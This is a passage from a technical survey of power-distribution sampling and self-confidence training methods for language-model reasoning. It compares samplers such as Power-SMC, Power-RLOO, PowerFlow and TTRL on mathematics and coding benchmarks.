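p(v)^α × ζ(v), where ζ(v) is the sum of p(continuation)^α over all continuations after v

The first factor is the one low-temperature sampling uses, and the second, ζ, is the correction it lacks. In the paper's toy model from the previous section, the first step is planning with probability 0.4 and guessing with probability 0.6. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling chooses planning only 16.5% of the time. After planning, the two possible answers have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, so ζ is about 0.81. After guessing, they have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so ζ is about 0.13. Including ζ raises the probability of planning to 55%.

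A real text has too many possible continuations to list, but ζ(v) is also the average of p(continuation)^(α−1) over continuations sampled from the model, so a program can estimate it from a few samples, called rollouts. The sampler generates eight rollouts for each of eight candidates at a time. To save time, it works in blocks of 192 tokens and cuts the rollouts short. Using so few rollouts biases the probabilities, and the method reduces this bias with the jackknife, a statistical technique that recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn. Without this correction, accuracy fell by an average of 4.29 points.

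The method beat Karan and Du's sampler in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks, by up to 13.4 points. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 75.8% and took 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5. On Qwen2.5-32B, one of the few larger models in this literature, it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 57.7% to 74.8% and HumanEval accuracy from 39.2% to 79.3%. A majority vote among 16 ordinary samples did worse in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the vote scored 78.9%, higher than both power sampling and GRPO.

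### Many partial texts at once

Power-SMC, by Azizi and colleagues, uses sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that track a population of weighted guesses. It writes 64 texts in parallel at temperature 1/α. After every token, it multiplies each text's weight by p(token)^α / q(token), where q is the token's probability at the lowered temperature. This ratio is the quantity s from the simplified acceptance rule. It depends on how concentrated the model's probabilities were at that point, but not on which token came up. Azizi and colleagues prove that no other way of proposing tokens has this property unless it looks ahead.

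Every 64 tokens, the program checks whether a few texts hold most of the weight. It does this by computing the effective sample size, 1 / (sum of the squared weights), where the weights sum to one. This size is 64 if all the texts have equal weight and 1 if a single text has all the weight. When it drops below 32, the program copies the heavy texts, discards the light ones and resets the weights. At the end, it returns one text, drawn at random in proportion to its weight.

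A text with an uncertain beginning loses weight quickly, even if it is leading to a good solution. To slow this loss, Power-SMC raises α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 76.2% with this gradual increase and 74.0% without it. Turning off the copying and discarding of texts reduced accuracy to 72.6%.

Power-SMC had the highest accuracy of the training-free methods in 13 of the 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. On MATH-500 it took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, while Karan and Du's method took 16 to 28 times as long. Power-SMC's times depend on the GPU having spare capacity, because the method computes 64 texts to return one. Its speed advantage would be smaller on a server already busy with other requests.

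Several later methods combine these parts differently. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) uses short rollouts to decide which partial texts to keep. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) has a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write the partial texts and weights them using the probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter one. It reports 10% higher pass@1 than the larger model gets by ordinary sampling. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adjusts α for each question over several rounds. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on HumanEval, the method's accuracy rose from 58.5% to 64.6% as the budget grew from 4 to 16 samples per question.

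### Cutting where the model is uncertain

A solution often depends on a few choices, such as whether to attempt a proof by induction or by contradiction, and most of the other tokens carry out those choices. If the choice comes within the first 20 tokens of a 600-token solution, a random cut gives the sampler a chance to change it only about 3% of the time. Most of the original sampler's computation therefore goes to rewording details.

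Zhou and colleagues look for these choices using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the next token is certain and high when many are plausible. Entropy can stay high for a while after a decision, so they look for jumps in entropy from one token to the next, and cut there with probability proportional to the fourth power of the jump. An extra factor in the acceptance rule corrects for the uneven choice of cuts, so the target is still the power distribution. They prove that, for an idealised tree of roughly equally good solutions, the number of steps needed grows with the number of decisions. With random cuts, it can grow with the number of tokens.

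To check that the jumps mark real decisions, another language model labeled cuts without being told which method had made them. On MATH-500, 19.6% of the entropy-based cuts fell at a decision point, compared with 5.6% of the random ones. On HumanEval the figures were 29.0% and 9.3%. The entropy-based cuts were about three times as likely to fall at a decision point, but most of them still did not.

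*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy mainly to save time. Its sampler leaves a block unrevised if the model was fairly certain of every token. In other blocks, it cuts just before the uncertain tokens and tries five new endings at once. One version can rewrite the whole text so far, while another uses less compute by rewriting only the current block. The sampler leaves out the correction for uneven cuts, so it only approximates the Metropolis–Hastings rule.

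The largest reported speed-up is 12.6 times, on HumanEval. On MATH-500, at the recommended settings, the faster version was 3.5 to 3.8 times as fast as the original sampler, and the slower one only 1.1 to 1.2 times. Averaged over eight runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two versions reached about 73.5% and 74.5%, and the original sampler reached 72.1%. On HumanEval and GPQA, the recommended settings gave no significant gain in accuracy. The paper's headline score of 75.8% on MATH-500 comes from a single run at the threshold that scored best on that benchmark, so the choice of threshold used the answer key.

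### The samplers under one roof

Each of these papers tested its own method on a different set-up. For example, Karan and Du report 32.9% for ordinary sampling from Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval, while Azizi and colleagues report 64.0%. Zhou and colleagues reran the main samplers together and averaged eight runs of each. They wrote their own versions of Scalable Power Sampling and Power-SMC, which may not exactly match the originals. The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

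| Sampler | MATH-500, as first reported | MATH-500, rerun | HumanEval, as first reported | HumanEval, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 68.3 | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| Original, random cuts | 74.8 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 59.8 |
| Scalable Power Sampling | 75.8 | 78.2 | 60.4 | 51.2 |
| Power-SMC | 76.1 | 78.9 | 64.0 | 55.2 |
| Entropy-based cuts | – | 79.0 | – | 59.9 |

The newer samplers did better on mathematics than first reported. Scalable Power Sampling and Power-SMC did no better on code than low-temperature sampling. Entropy-based cuts had the highest average in both columns of the table, but their advantage over random cuts was statistically significant in only two of six paired tests, which covered two models and three benchmarks.

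The rerun also gives a better estimate of how much the original sampler improves on low-temperature sampling. Across five models, two of them instruction-tuned, the gain was 2 to 5 points on MATH-500 and 2 to 4 on HumanEval. On GPQA it ranged from −0.7 to +1.2 points, so the improvement Karan and Du found there did not replicate. Their GPQA scores came from single runs on 198 questions, and Guo and colleagues found that the sampler's score on this benchmark had a standard deviation of about 4 points between runs.

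The speed-ups did not carry over well either. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Power-SMC took about as long as the original sampler, Scalable Power Sampling took nearly twice as long, and ordinary sampling was about ten times faster than any of them. A likely reason is that Azizi and colleagues timed everything without a specialised inference engine, while Zhou and colleagues used vLLM, which is built to process many requests efficiently. Guo and colleagues reimplemented the original sampler in vLLM before measuring their own speed-up, because otherwise some of the gain would have come from the software.

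Power sampling uses many tokens, so it is fairer to compare it with best-of-N at the same token budget than with a single sample. Zhou and colleagues drew ordinary samples until they had used as many tokens as their entropy-based sampler, then kept the sample with the highest average log-probability per token. For mathematics, this much simpler method achieved most of the gain. On MATH-500 it scored 75.7% against their sampler's 78.8% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and 78.2% against 80.1% with Qwen3-8B-Base. On HumanEval, their sampler led by more than nine points with both models, though with Qwen2.5-Math-7B it lost slightly to best-of-N with low-temperature samples.

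### Variety, and the case for a latent ability

To check whether sharpening makes a model repeat the same answer, Karan and Du measured pass@k with Qwen2.5-Math-7B for up to 16 samples. On MATH-500, power sampling beat both GRPO and the base model at small k. The base model caught up as k grew, while GRPO levelled off early. Azizi and colleagues found the same pattern, with both the original sampler and Power-SMC reaching about 98% at k = 16, while GRPO flattened near 90% after seven or eight samples. On HumanEval the difference was smaller, and GRPO stayed ahead of the base model until k = 16. These comparisons use equal numbers of samples, but power samples take more computation. Karan and Du estimate that 16 of them use as many tokens as about 140 ordinary samples.

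*Scalable Power Sampling* measured repetition by sampling eight answers to each of 100 MATH-500 problems. The rate of duplicate answers was 58.3% for low-temperature sampling, 62.5% for the paper's own sampler and 83.3% for GRPO. GRPO's higher accuracy can't explain much of the gap between it and the paper's sampler. A more accurate model does repeat itself more often, because each problem has only one right answer, but GRPO was less than three points more accurate on MATH-500.

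Karan and Du conclude that "base model capabilities are underutilized at sampling time" and that high probability under the base model is closely associated with strong reasoning. *Scalable Power Sampling* states that latent reasoning capabilities "are accessible via distribution sharpening", and *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* describes the bottleneck as finding correct solutions that the model already considers fairly probable. The pass@k curves support a modest version of these claims, that the sampler makes correct answers more frequent without extending the range of problems the model can solve. But because the curves are benchmark averages, they can't distinguish latent capability from reduced variance.

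If GRPO also works mainly by sharpening, power sampling should add little to a model already trained with GRPO. *Scalable Power Sampling* tested this on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL. Power sampling raised the model's accuracy from 49.2% to 50.2% on MATH-500, from 52.4% to 54.9% on HumanEval and from 33.3% to 36.4% on GPQA. For the corresponding model without GRPO, the gains were larger on MATH-500 (10.2 points) and HumanEval (7.2 points), but the same 3.1 points on GPQA.

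## Do these samplers succeed because they sharpen?

Most of the samplers in the previous section would draw from the power distribution if they could run forever, and their designers credit the gains in accuracy to that target. But each sampler also generates several versions of a text and keeps the ones to which the model assigns higher probability. This simpler process alone might explain the gains. Talwar and colleagues tested this by measuring how close the samplers come to the power distribution, and then by training models to match it directly.

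### How the samplers miss their target

A sampler that follows the power distribution must sometimes move from a more probable text to a less probable one. Talwar and colleagues ran Karan and Du's sampler for 400 steps and compared it with a hill-climber, a version that uses only the probabilities of the two texts and omits the correction for how the sampler makes its proposals. As α rose, the sampler behaved more like the hill-climber. It accepted almost only more probable texts, and then it got stuck. Each step rewrites a long stretch of text, so the log-probabilities of two versions can differ by tens of units. A difference of 10 means that one version is 22,000 times as probable as the other.

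This explanation doesn't quite fit Karan and Du's settings. They sample proposals at temperature 1/α, so the probabilities of the texts cancel and acceptance depends only on how certain the next-token predictions are. The decision can still be just as lopsided. At α = 4, the sampler accepts a version with three additional 50/50 choices between two tokens only about once in 500 tries, so it climbs towards texts with more certain predictions rather than more probable texts.

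*Scalable Power Sampling* scores each candidate by an average over rollouts, each weighted by its probability raised to the power α − 1. Suppose two rollouts have log-probabilities of −60 and −65. At α = 4, the first has e^15, or about 3.3 million, times the weight of the second, so it almost entirely determines the average. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the method picks the candidate with the most probable rollout. For this sampler they offer only that argument, and they did not include the sampler in their accuracy tests.

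They did measure Power-SMC, the sampler that writes 64 weighted texts in parallel. At α = 4, its effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, the interval between checks. The program then copied the few texts with large weights, and the effective sample size fell again. By the end, the 64 texts had only six distinct openings among them. On one MATH-500 problem, the final texts had nearly the same log-probability whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4, although a larger α should have favored more probable texts. Azizi and colleagues, who designed Power-SMC, had noted that only about 14 of the 64 texts are kept in a typical round of copying. To address this, they raise α gradually, but only over the first 100 tokens.

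Karan and Du found that accuracy hardly changed for α above 2 and took this as a sign of robustness, but a sampler that ignores α would produce the same result.

### Selection without the power distribution

To test whether selection is enough, Talwar and colleagues built a method that is not designed to follow the power distribution. It generates 16 texts at low temperature. After every 64 tokens, it keeps the four with the highest log-probability and copies them to get back to 16. The table compares this "best-of-N with resampling" with ordinary best-of-N, Power-SMC and their own training method, Power-RLOO. Each figure is the percentage correct on a single final answer, with α = 4. Qwen2.5-7B is the only base model in the table.

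| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: MATH-500 | GPQA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: MATH-500 | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct: MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 28.6 | 73.1 | 35.9 | 38.9 | 29.1 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 31.4 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 41.7 | 29.4 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 31.9 | 76.9 | 35.8 | 46.6 | 28.0 |
| Best-of-N, mean log-probability | 67.2 | 32.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
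| Best-of-N, total log-probability | 62.6 | 32.2 | 75.9 | 36.5 | 43.8 | 28.6 |
| Best-of-N with resampling | 70.0 | 29.7 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 45.6 | 26.5 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | collapsed | 78.4 | 41.0 | 43.6 | 29.2 |

On MATH-500, the selection method reproduces most or all of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling: 6.9 of 7.5 points for the base model, all 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and 3.9 of 4.9 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Simple best-of-N, which returns whichever of N independent samples has the highest mean log-probability, recovers more than half of the base model's gain, so that part of the gain doesn't require a search for rare solutions.

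The match is poorer on GPQA, where best-of-N with resampling did worse than low temperature for all three models and Power-SMC beat it by 1.5 to 3.2 points. But GPQA scores can differ by several points between runs of the same sampler.

Azizi and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about best-of-N. They found that Power-SMC did better than choosing the sample with the highest log-likelihood from 64 ordinary samples, in all six combinations of two models and three benchmarks. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 71.5% against 67.0%, and on HumanEval 78.1% against 65.9%. The choice of scoring rule may explain much of the disagreement. In the table above, ranking by total log-probability is the weakest form of best-of-N for the base model, slightly worse than taking one low-temperature sample. The HumanEval result is harder to explain this way, since Talwar and colleagues tested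 no programming tasks. However, Zhou and colleagues reran Power-SMC on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it did no better than low-temperature sampling.

Selecting texts by log-probability is still sharpening in the broad sense used by Huang and colleagues, because it shifts the output towards texts that the model scores highly. But the evidence on mathematics counts against the narrower claim that sampling from the power distribution produces the gains.

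### Training a model to match the power distribution

A sampler that misses its target can't show whether the target is any good. Talwar and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models to follow the power distribution directly. Their method, Power-RLOO, minimises the average of

log π(x) − α log p(x)

over texts x that the trained model π writes itself, where p is the original model. This quantity equals KL(π ‖ p_α) − log Z. As in the reinforcement learning problem described earlier, the optimum is p_α, and training never needs to compute Z.

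The loss is a sum of one term per token. For each question, the model writes 32 solutions. A token's score is its own loss plus the loss of all later tokens in its solution, minus the average of the same sum at that position in the other solutions. The "leave-one-out" in RLOO refers to this comparison. The update makes a token more likely if its sum is below that average.

Training starts from low-temperature sampling at t = 1/α, which already supplies one of the two factors in the power distribution's next-token rule. A small set of added weights only needs to learn the other factor, ζ, which measures how probable the continuations are. Initially, a token's penalty depends only on how uncertain the model was at that position, so training first favors tokens that lead to more certain continuations. Training runs for 200 steps at each of α = 1.5, 2, 3 and 4.

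Power-RLOO's results varied by model. It had the best scores of any method with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA. With Phi-3.5-mini, it beat low temperature by 1.9 points on MATH-500 but trailed Power-SMC by 3 points. With the base model, training collapsed into very short outputs, and the paper gives no score. Talwar and colleagues conclude that following the power distribution closely helps only when the model is already well suited to the task.

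Each model had only one training run, so leads of a point or two are weak evidence. It is also uncertain how close Power-RLOO came to its target. The loss includes the unknown log Z, so a falling loss shows progress but not the remaining distance. This form of the KL divergence also barely penalises a model for ignoring part of the target. Still, the collapse on the base model is what one would expect from the mathematics of the power distribution.

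### Why exact sharpening favors short texts

Every token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a particular text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, and one of 200 tokens about 1 in 1.4 billion. A base model still writes long solutions because there are so many of them that their combined probability is large. Raising each text's probability to a power α > 1 reduces the weight of long texts more than that of short ones. In this example, ten extra tokens multiply a text's weight by 0.35 under the base model, but by 0.015 at α = 4.

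Suppose a model responds to a problem with a bare 20-token guess 10% of the time and with a 200-token worked solution 90% of the time. If every token has a probability of 0.9, there are about eight equally probable guesses and about 1.4 billion equally probable worked solutions. When a share P of the probability is spread equally over M texts, their combined weight after sharpening is

M × (P/M)^α = P^α / M^(α−1)

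The large M of the worked solutions now reduces their share of samples as α rises. The share of guesses grows from 10% at α = 1 to 37% at α = 1.1 and 99.8% at α = 1.5. At α = 4, the model almost never works through the problem. The toy example of planning and guessing in *Scalable Power Sampling* avoided this difficulty because both routes had the same length.

Real solutions are not equally probable, so the effect is less extreme in practice. A model that rarely guesses is also less prone to the collapse. If the guesses in this example had a total probability of one in a billion, worked solutions would still dominate at α = 4. This is consistent with what Talwar and colleagues suggest, that instruct models escape the collapse because their training strongly influences how long their answers are.

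Chen, Chen and colleagues (*PowerFlow*, 2026) found the same problem independently. They trained models towards p^α with two different algorithms, and responses got shorter almost at once with both. Azizi and colleagues also noticed that applying a high α from the first token tends to cut short the reasoning of Qwen3-4B, a model tuned to reason at length.

Karan and Du's sampler shows no such effect, and its solutions were longer on average than the base model's. This is further evidence that the sampler does not reach the power distribution. One likely reason its solutions don't get shorter is that it compares two versions only up to the end of the current block, so they usually have the same number of tokens, and length matters only when one finishes early. Talwar and colleagues argue that Power-SMC and best-of-N likewise avoid the collapse only because they don't converge.

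### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is to rank texts by their average log-probability per token. This works fairly well for choosing among finished samples, and it raised the base model's best-of-N score on MATH-500 from 62.6% to 67.2%. It is risky as a training goal because a model can raise its average by adding predictable words. If a solution has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, adding 100 repetitive tokens at 0.99 raises the geometric mean of the token probabilities from 0.9 to 0.94. When Chen and colleagues trained on the per-token average, accuracy improved at first and then fell as the model learned to repeat itself.

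Their own method, PowerFlow, aims for a distribution proportional to

p(x)^α × exp(−λ × length of x)

and learns a value of λ for each question. A negative λ rewards length. In the example above, multiplying a text's weight by about 1.37 for every token would cancel the penalty at α = 4 and leave the worked solutions far ahead. Texts of the same length keep the order they have under the power distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with a given average length, one of this form has the smallest KL divergence from p^α.

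PowerFlow did work on base models. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and α = 4, it averaged 42.2% over six mathematics and science benchmarks, compared with 35.9% for low-temperature sampling, 39.8% for Karan and Du's sampler and 42.4% for GRPO. But the training also penalised responses that did not put the final answer in the required box, which is unrelated to sharpening. A control run with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept the penalty but set α to 1, which means no sharpening. The average rose from 20.9% to 29.9% in the control run and to 34.3% with full PowerFlow, so formatting accounted for about two thirds of the gain on that model.

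### Does mild sharpening uncover latent ability?

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, Talwar and colleagues found that Power-RLOO's pass@k fell as α increased, as expected from a method that narrows a model's outputs. But at α = 1.5 and large k, it was higher than without sharpening. They take this as a sign that mild sharpening brings out reasoning the model already had but rarely produced.

If Power-RLOO stayed near its target, it gained by producing rare solutions more often, which we would expect from eliciting a latent capability rather than from reducing variance.

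The power distribution may not be what raised pass@k, however. Talwar and colleagues switched off filters such as nucleus sampling, so ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1 occasionally picks an unlikely token, which can ruin a solution. Power-RLOO at α = 1.5 samples at a temperature of 0.67, and lowering the temperature a little might raise pass@k just as much without any training. In the Codex study, the best temperature for pass@100 was 0.8 for one small model. The paper compares α = 1.5 with α = 1, but the fair comparison would be with plain sampling at 0.67. The result also comes from one training run on an instruct model, so it is only suggestive about base models.

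### What sharpening does to a vote

A sharpened sampler with good pass@k results can still be a poor source of candidates for a majority vote, because the vote also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among wrong answers. In the setting that Yang and colleagues studied most closely, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct solution from 0.433 to 0.464. But the correct answer's average lead over the most probable wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072, so the wrong answer was ahead on average.

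Their experiments used three post-trained models. The benchmarks were BigCodeBench (programming), LiveAoPSBench (competition mathematics) and PHYSICS (university physics). For each problem, they drew eight ordinary samples and compared a plain vote with one that weighted each sample by p(x)^(α−1), with α = 4. For code, they chose the program most similar to the others. The figures are benchmark scores in percent.

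| Benchmark | Model | One sample | Plain vote | Power-weighted vote | SoftSat vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron-4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron-4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral-8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
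| PHYSICS | Nemotron-4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral-8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |

The power-weighted vote did worse than the plain vote in every mathematics and physics setting. With Nemotron-4B, it did worse than even a single sample in both subjects.

These results apply less directly to power sampling than they seem to. A solution whose log-probability is 5 units higher than another's gets 3.3 million times its weight, so the most probable of the eight samples usually decides the vote. The experiment therefore effectively compares majority voting with best-of-8 by total log-probability, a rule that favors short solutions, which could be why the weighted vote scored below a single sample on Nemotron-4B. Yang and colleagues checked their shortcut on 1,118 multi-step reasoning questions and found that a weighted vote within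 one Power-SMC run gave the same answer as a plain vote over eight separate runs 99.55% of the time. But they reweighted texts from Power-SMC in that check, whereas they reweighted ordinary samples in the main experiment.

Their repair, SoftSat, weights each of the eight samples by its probability rank instead of its probability. The three most probable samples get equal weight, and no sample counts more than about twice as much as any other. SoftSat beat the plain vote in five of nine settings and tied in one, but never gained more than 1.5 points. It removes most of the harm by keeping the vote close to a plain one.

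*Chopthin-Consensus Power Sampling* (Ahmadi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed Power-SMC, also moves towards voting. It reports that the weights of the finished texts do not favor the correct ones. Its method counts the answers of all the distinct texts instead of drawing one text by weight. With Power-SMC otherwise unchanged, this raised MATH-500 accuracy from 77.0% to 79.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 74.2% to 76.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gentler pruning, which keeps more of the low-weight texts, raised the first model's accuracy further to 81.4% but lowered the second's to 76.0%. The paper does not compare these results with a majority vote over the same number of independent samples, so the benefit of sharpening before the vote remains unknown.

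### Sharpening the answer instead

Arzhantsev and colleagues sharpen the total probability of each answer, which they call marginal sharpening. Their program has the model write 32 separate lines of reasoning, then composes one answer from all of them, token by token. In the simplest version, it multiplies each candidate token's probabilities across the lines of reasoning and then rescales the products. If one token has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 after two lines of reasoning, and the only other candidate has 0.1 and 0.2, the products are 0.72 and 0.02, which gives the first token a rescaled probability of 0.97.

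They tested three Qwen3 models that reason before answering. The table shows percent accuracy for the two larger models, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens. HumanEval+ is HumanEval with stricter tests. Power sampling was too slow to finish on Qwen3-8B, where one problem took more than four hours.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Vote of 32 | Marginal sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
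| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 70.9 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| | HumanEval+ | 84.3 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 26.6 | 30.3 | 27.4 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 84.5 | – | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| | HumanEval+ | 84.0 | – | 85.4 | 87.8 |
| | LiveCodeBench | 29.6 | – | 30.9 | 34.3 |

Power sampling did slightly worse on mathematics than one ordinary sample and 15 points worse than a vote. A second table in the paper gives power sampling 64.8% instead of 69.4%. Power sampling helped on code, and it matched marginal sharpening on LiveCodeBench. Marginal sharpening was much faster, taking about 3 minutes per HumanEval+ problem with Qwen3-4B, compared with 115 minutes for power sampling.

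Part of power sampling's advantage on code may come from finishing within the token limit. When Arzhantsev and colleagues limited Qwen3-4B to 2,048 tokens on HumanEval+, ordinary sampling scored 20.7% and power sampling 48.2%. When the limit was four times as high, the gap shrank to 5 points. A preference for shorter reasoning would produce this pattern, but power sampling had no similar advantage on MATH-500 at any limit.

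Marginal sharpening is also inexact, because it ignores how each token of the answer affects the rest. Arzhantsev and colleagues tried a version that follows the target more closely, using Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, but this again made no practical difference. Both versions produced a usable program in 62 cases. Of these pairs, 41 were identical, 15 differed only in details such as variable names, and the other 6 used the same logic.

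### What defenders of power sampling can still maintain

The accuracy gains on mathematics do not depend on the theory. In experiments by Talwar and colleagues, Power-SMC beat low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 by 1.5 to 7.5 points for all three models. Karan and Du called their algorithm approximate from the start. Someone who only wants better answers from a base model can use these samplers whether or not they converge.

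Defenders can also point out that the samplers preserve variety. Talwar and colleagues found poor pass@k for Power-SMC, but they measured it on texts from a single run, and those texts share most of their ancestors. Azizi and colleagues drew each sample from a separate run and found no such loss up to k = 16.

The power distribution may still be useful in a modified form. Power-RLOO did best with the one model that combined strong mathematics with stable response lengths, and PowerFlow's correction made a similar target workable for base models. Faster samplers might also come closer to the original target. *PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) made Karan and Du's sampler faster by a median factor of 1.71 without changing its accept-or-reject rule. But that speedup helps little if the sampler is still stuck after 400 moves, and if the sampler did converge when run on a base model,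 the length problem would get worse.

The samplers' success is weak evidence that the power distribution is the right description of a base model's hidden reasoning, because on mathematics simple selection achieves nearly the same gains and voting often does better. The case for power sampling is stronger for programs and open-ended text, where a simple vote works poorly because answers rarely match.

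## What happens when a model is trained on its own confidence or consensus?

Power sampling requires extra computation on every question. Training can instead build the preference for probable outputs into the model, so that one ordinary sample is enough. Power-RLOO and PowerFlow do this using the original model's probabilities, which stay fixed during training. Most label-free training scores outputs with the current model, so the reward changes as the model does. This usually brings quick gains, but on large sets of problems it eventually reverses them.

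### Two families of reward

Confidence rewards look at the next-token probabilities within a single output. Self-certainty, from *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* by Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), is one of them:

r(y) = (1/T) × sum over positions t of KL(U ‖ p_t)

T is the number of tokens in the output y, p_t is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, and U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50/50 prediction scores 0, a 90/10 prediction 0.51 and a 99/1 prediction 1.61. Several other 2025 papers proposed similar rewards. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* rewards low average entropy, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* rewards either low entropy or a high log-probability, and *Confidence Is All You Need* uses the probability of the whole output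 as the reward.

Agreement rewards compare the final answers of several outputs. The best-known method is test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, apply to the questions of a benchmark without using its answers. For each question, the model generates 64 solutions, and the most frequent final answer becomes the label:

r(y) = 1 if the answer in y matches the majority answer, and 0 otherwise

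GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 solutions as if the label were correct. The next round takes a new vote with the updated model. The table shows accuracy on a single try before and after training. Each benchmark has a separate training run. AMC is a set of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, which are easier than AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
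| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, while those on GPQA's science questions are small or absent.

### What a vote does to one problem

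Suppose the model gives the majority answer with probability p, added up over all the solutions that reach it. From the formula for the KL-regularised optimum given earlier, the best response to the vote reward multiplies the probability of each of these solutions by e^(1/β), leaves the others alone, and rescales. The total before rescaling is p × e^(1/β) + (1 − p), so the new probability of the majority answer is

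p′ = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With p = 0.4 and β = 1, this gives 1.087 / 1.687, or 0.64. Equivalently, each update multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β). A second update, starting from the new model, raises the probability to 0.83, and a third raises it to 0.93. The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so the probability of a wrong majority answer grows just as fast.

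The effect is similar to sharpening answers with a power α, except that a vote update shrinks all the losing answers by the same factor. In the earlier example with answer probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, sharpening with α = 4 left the second answer almost unchanged at 0.34, while one vote update cuts it to 0.21.

He and colleagues prove where repeated updates lead. Their theorem makes two assumptions:

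- The majority answer stays the same throughout training.
- Every update raises the probability of that answer.

The probability of the answer that won the first vote then converges geometrically to 1. The final model produces only solutions that reach that answer, in the same relative proportions as the original model.

The second assumption is not enough for the proof, because a probability could rise at every update and still level off at 0.5. The proof also assumes that each update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to the optimum. Near the end of training, each update then multiplies the remaining probability of other answers by at most 1 − η × (1 − e^(−1/β)). The theorem gives this factor as e^(−1/β), which is exact only when every update reaches the optimum (η = 1). With β = 1, each update removes 63% of the other answers' remaining probability if η = 1, but only about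 6% if η = 0.1.

The theorem also defines drift relative to the current model at each step. A penalty for drifting from the original model would instead stop the process early. In the example with p = 0.4, the optimum would stay at 0.64 however long training lasted.

He and colleagues checked the assumptions by training on four problems one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from between 7% and 15% at the start to at least 98.5% after 50 steps. Ordinary training runs use far fewer samples per vote. If a model splits 60/40 between two answers, a vote among eight samples picks the less common one about 29% of the time, with ties broken at random. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error, which more samples can fix, from cases where the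 model's most common answer is itself wrong and more samples don't help.

For confidence rewards, He and colleagues offer only a proof sketch, which requires more probable outputs to earn higher rewards. Self-certainty doesn't guarantee this, because it depends on how concentrated the distribution is at each position, not on which token the model drew. They still expect self-certainty to sharpen the model, since it pushes predictions away from a uniform distribution.

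### Rise and fall

In one experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Early on, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers. As training continued, the votes became more unanimous and the reward kept rising, but accuracy on the tests fell, a pattern researchers call collapse.

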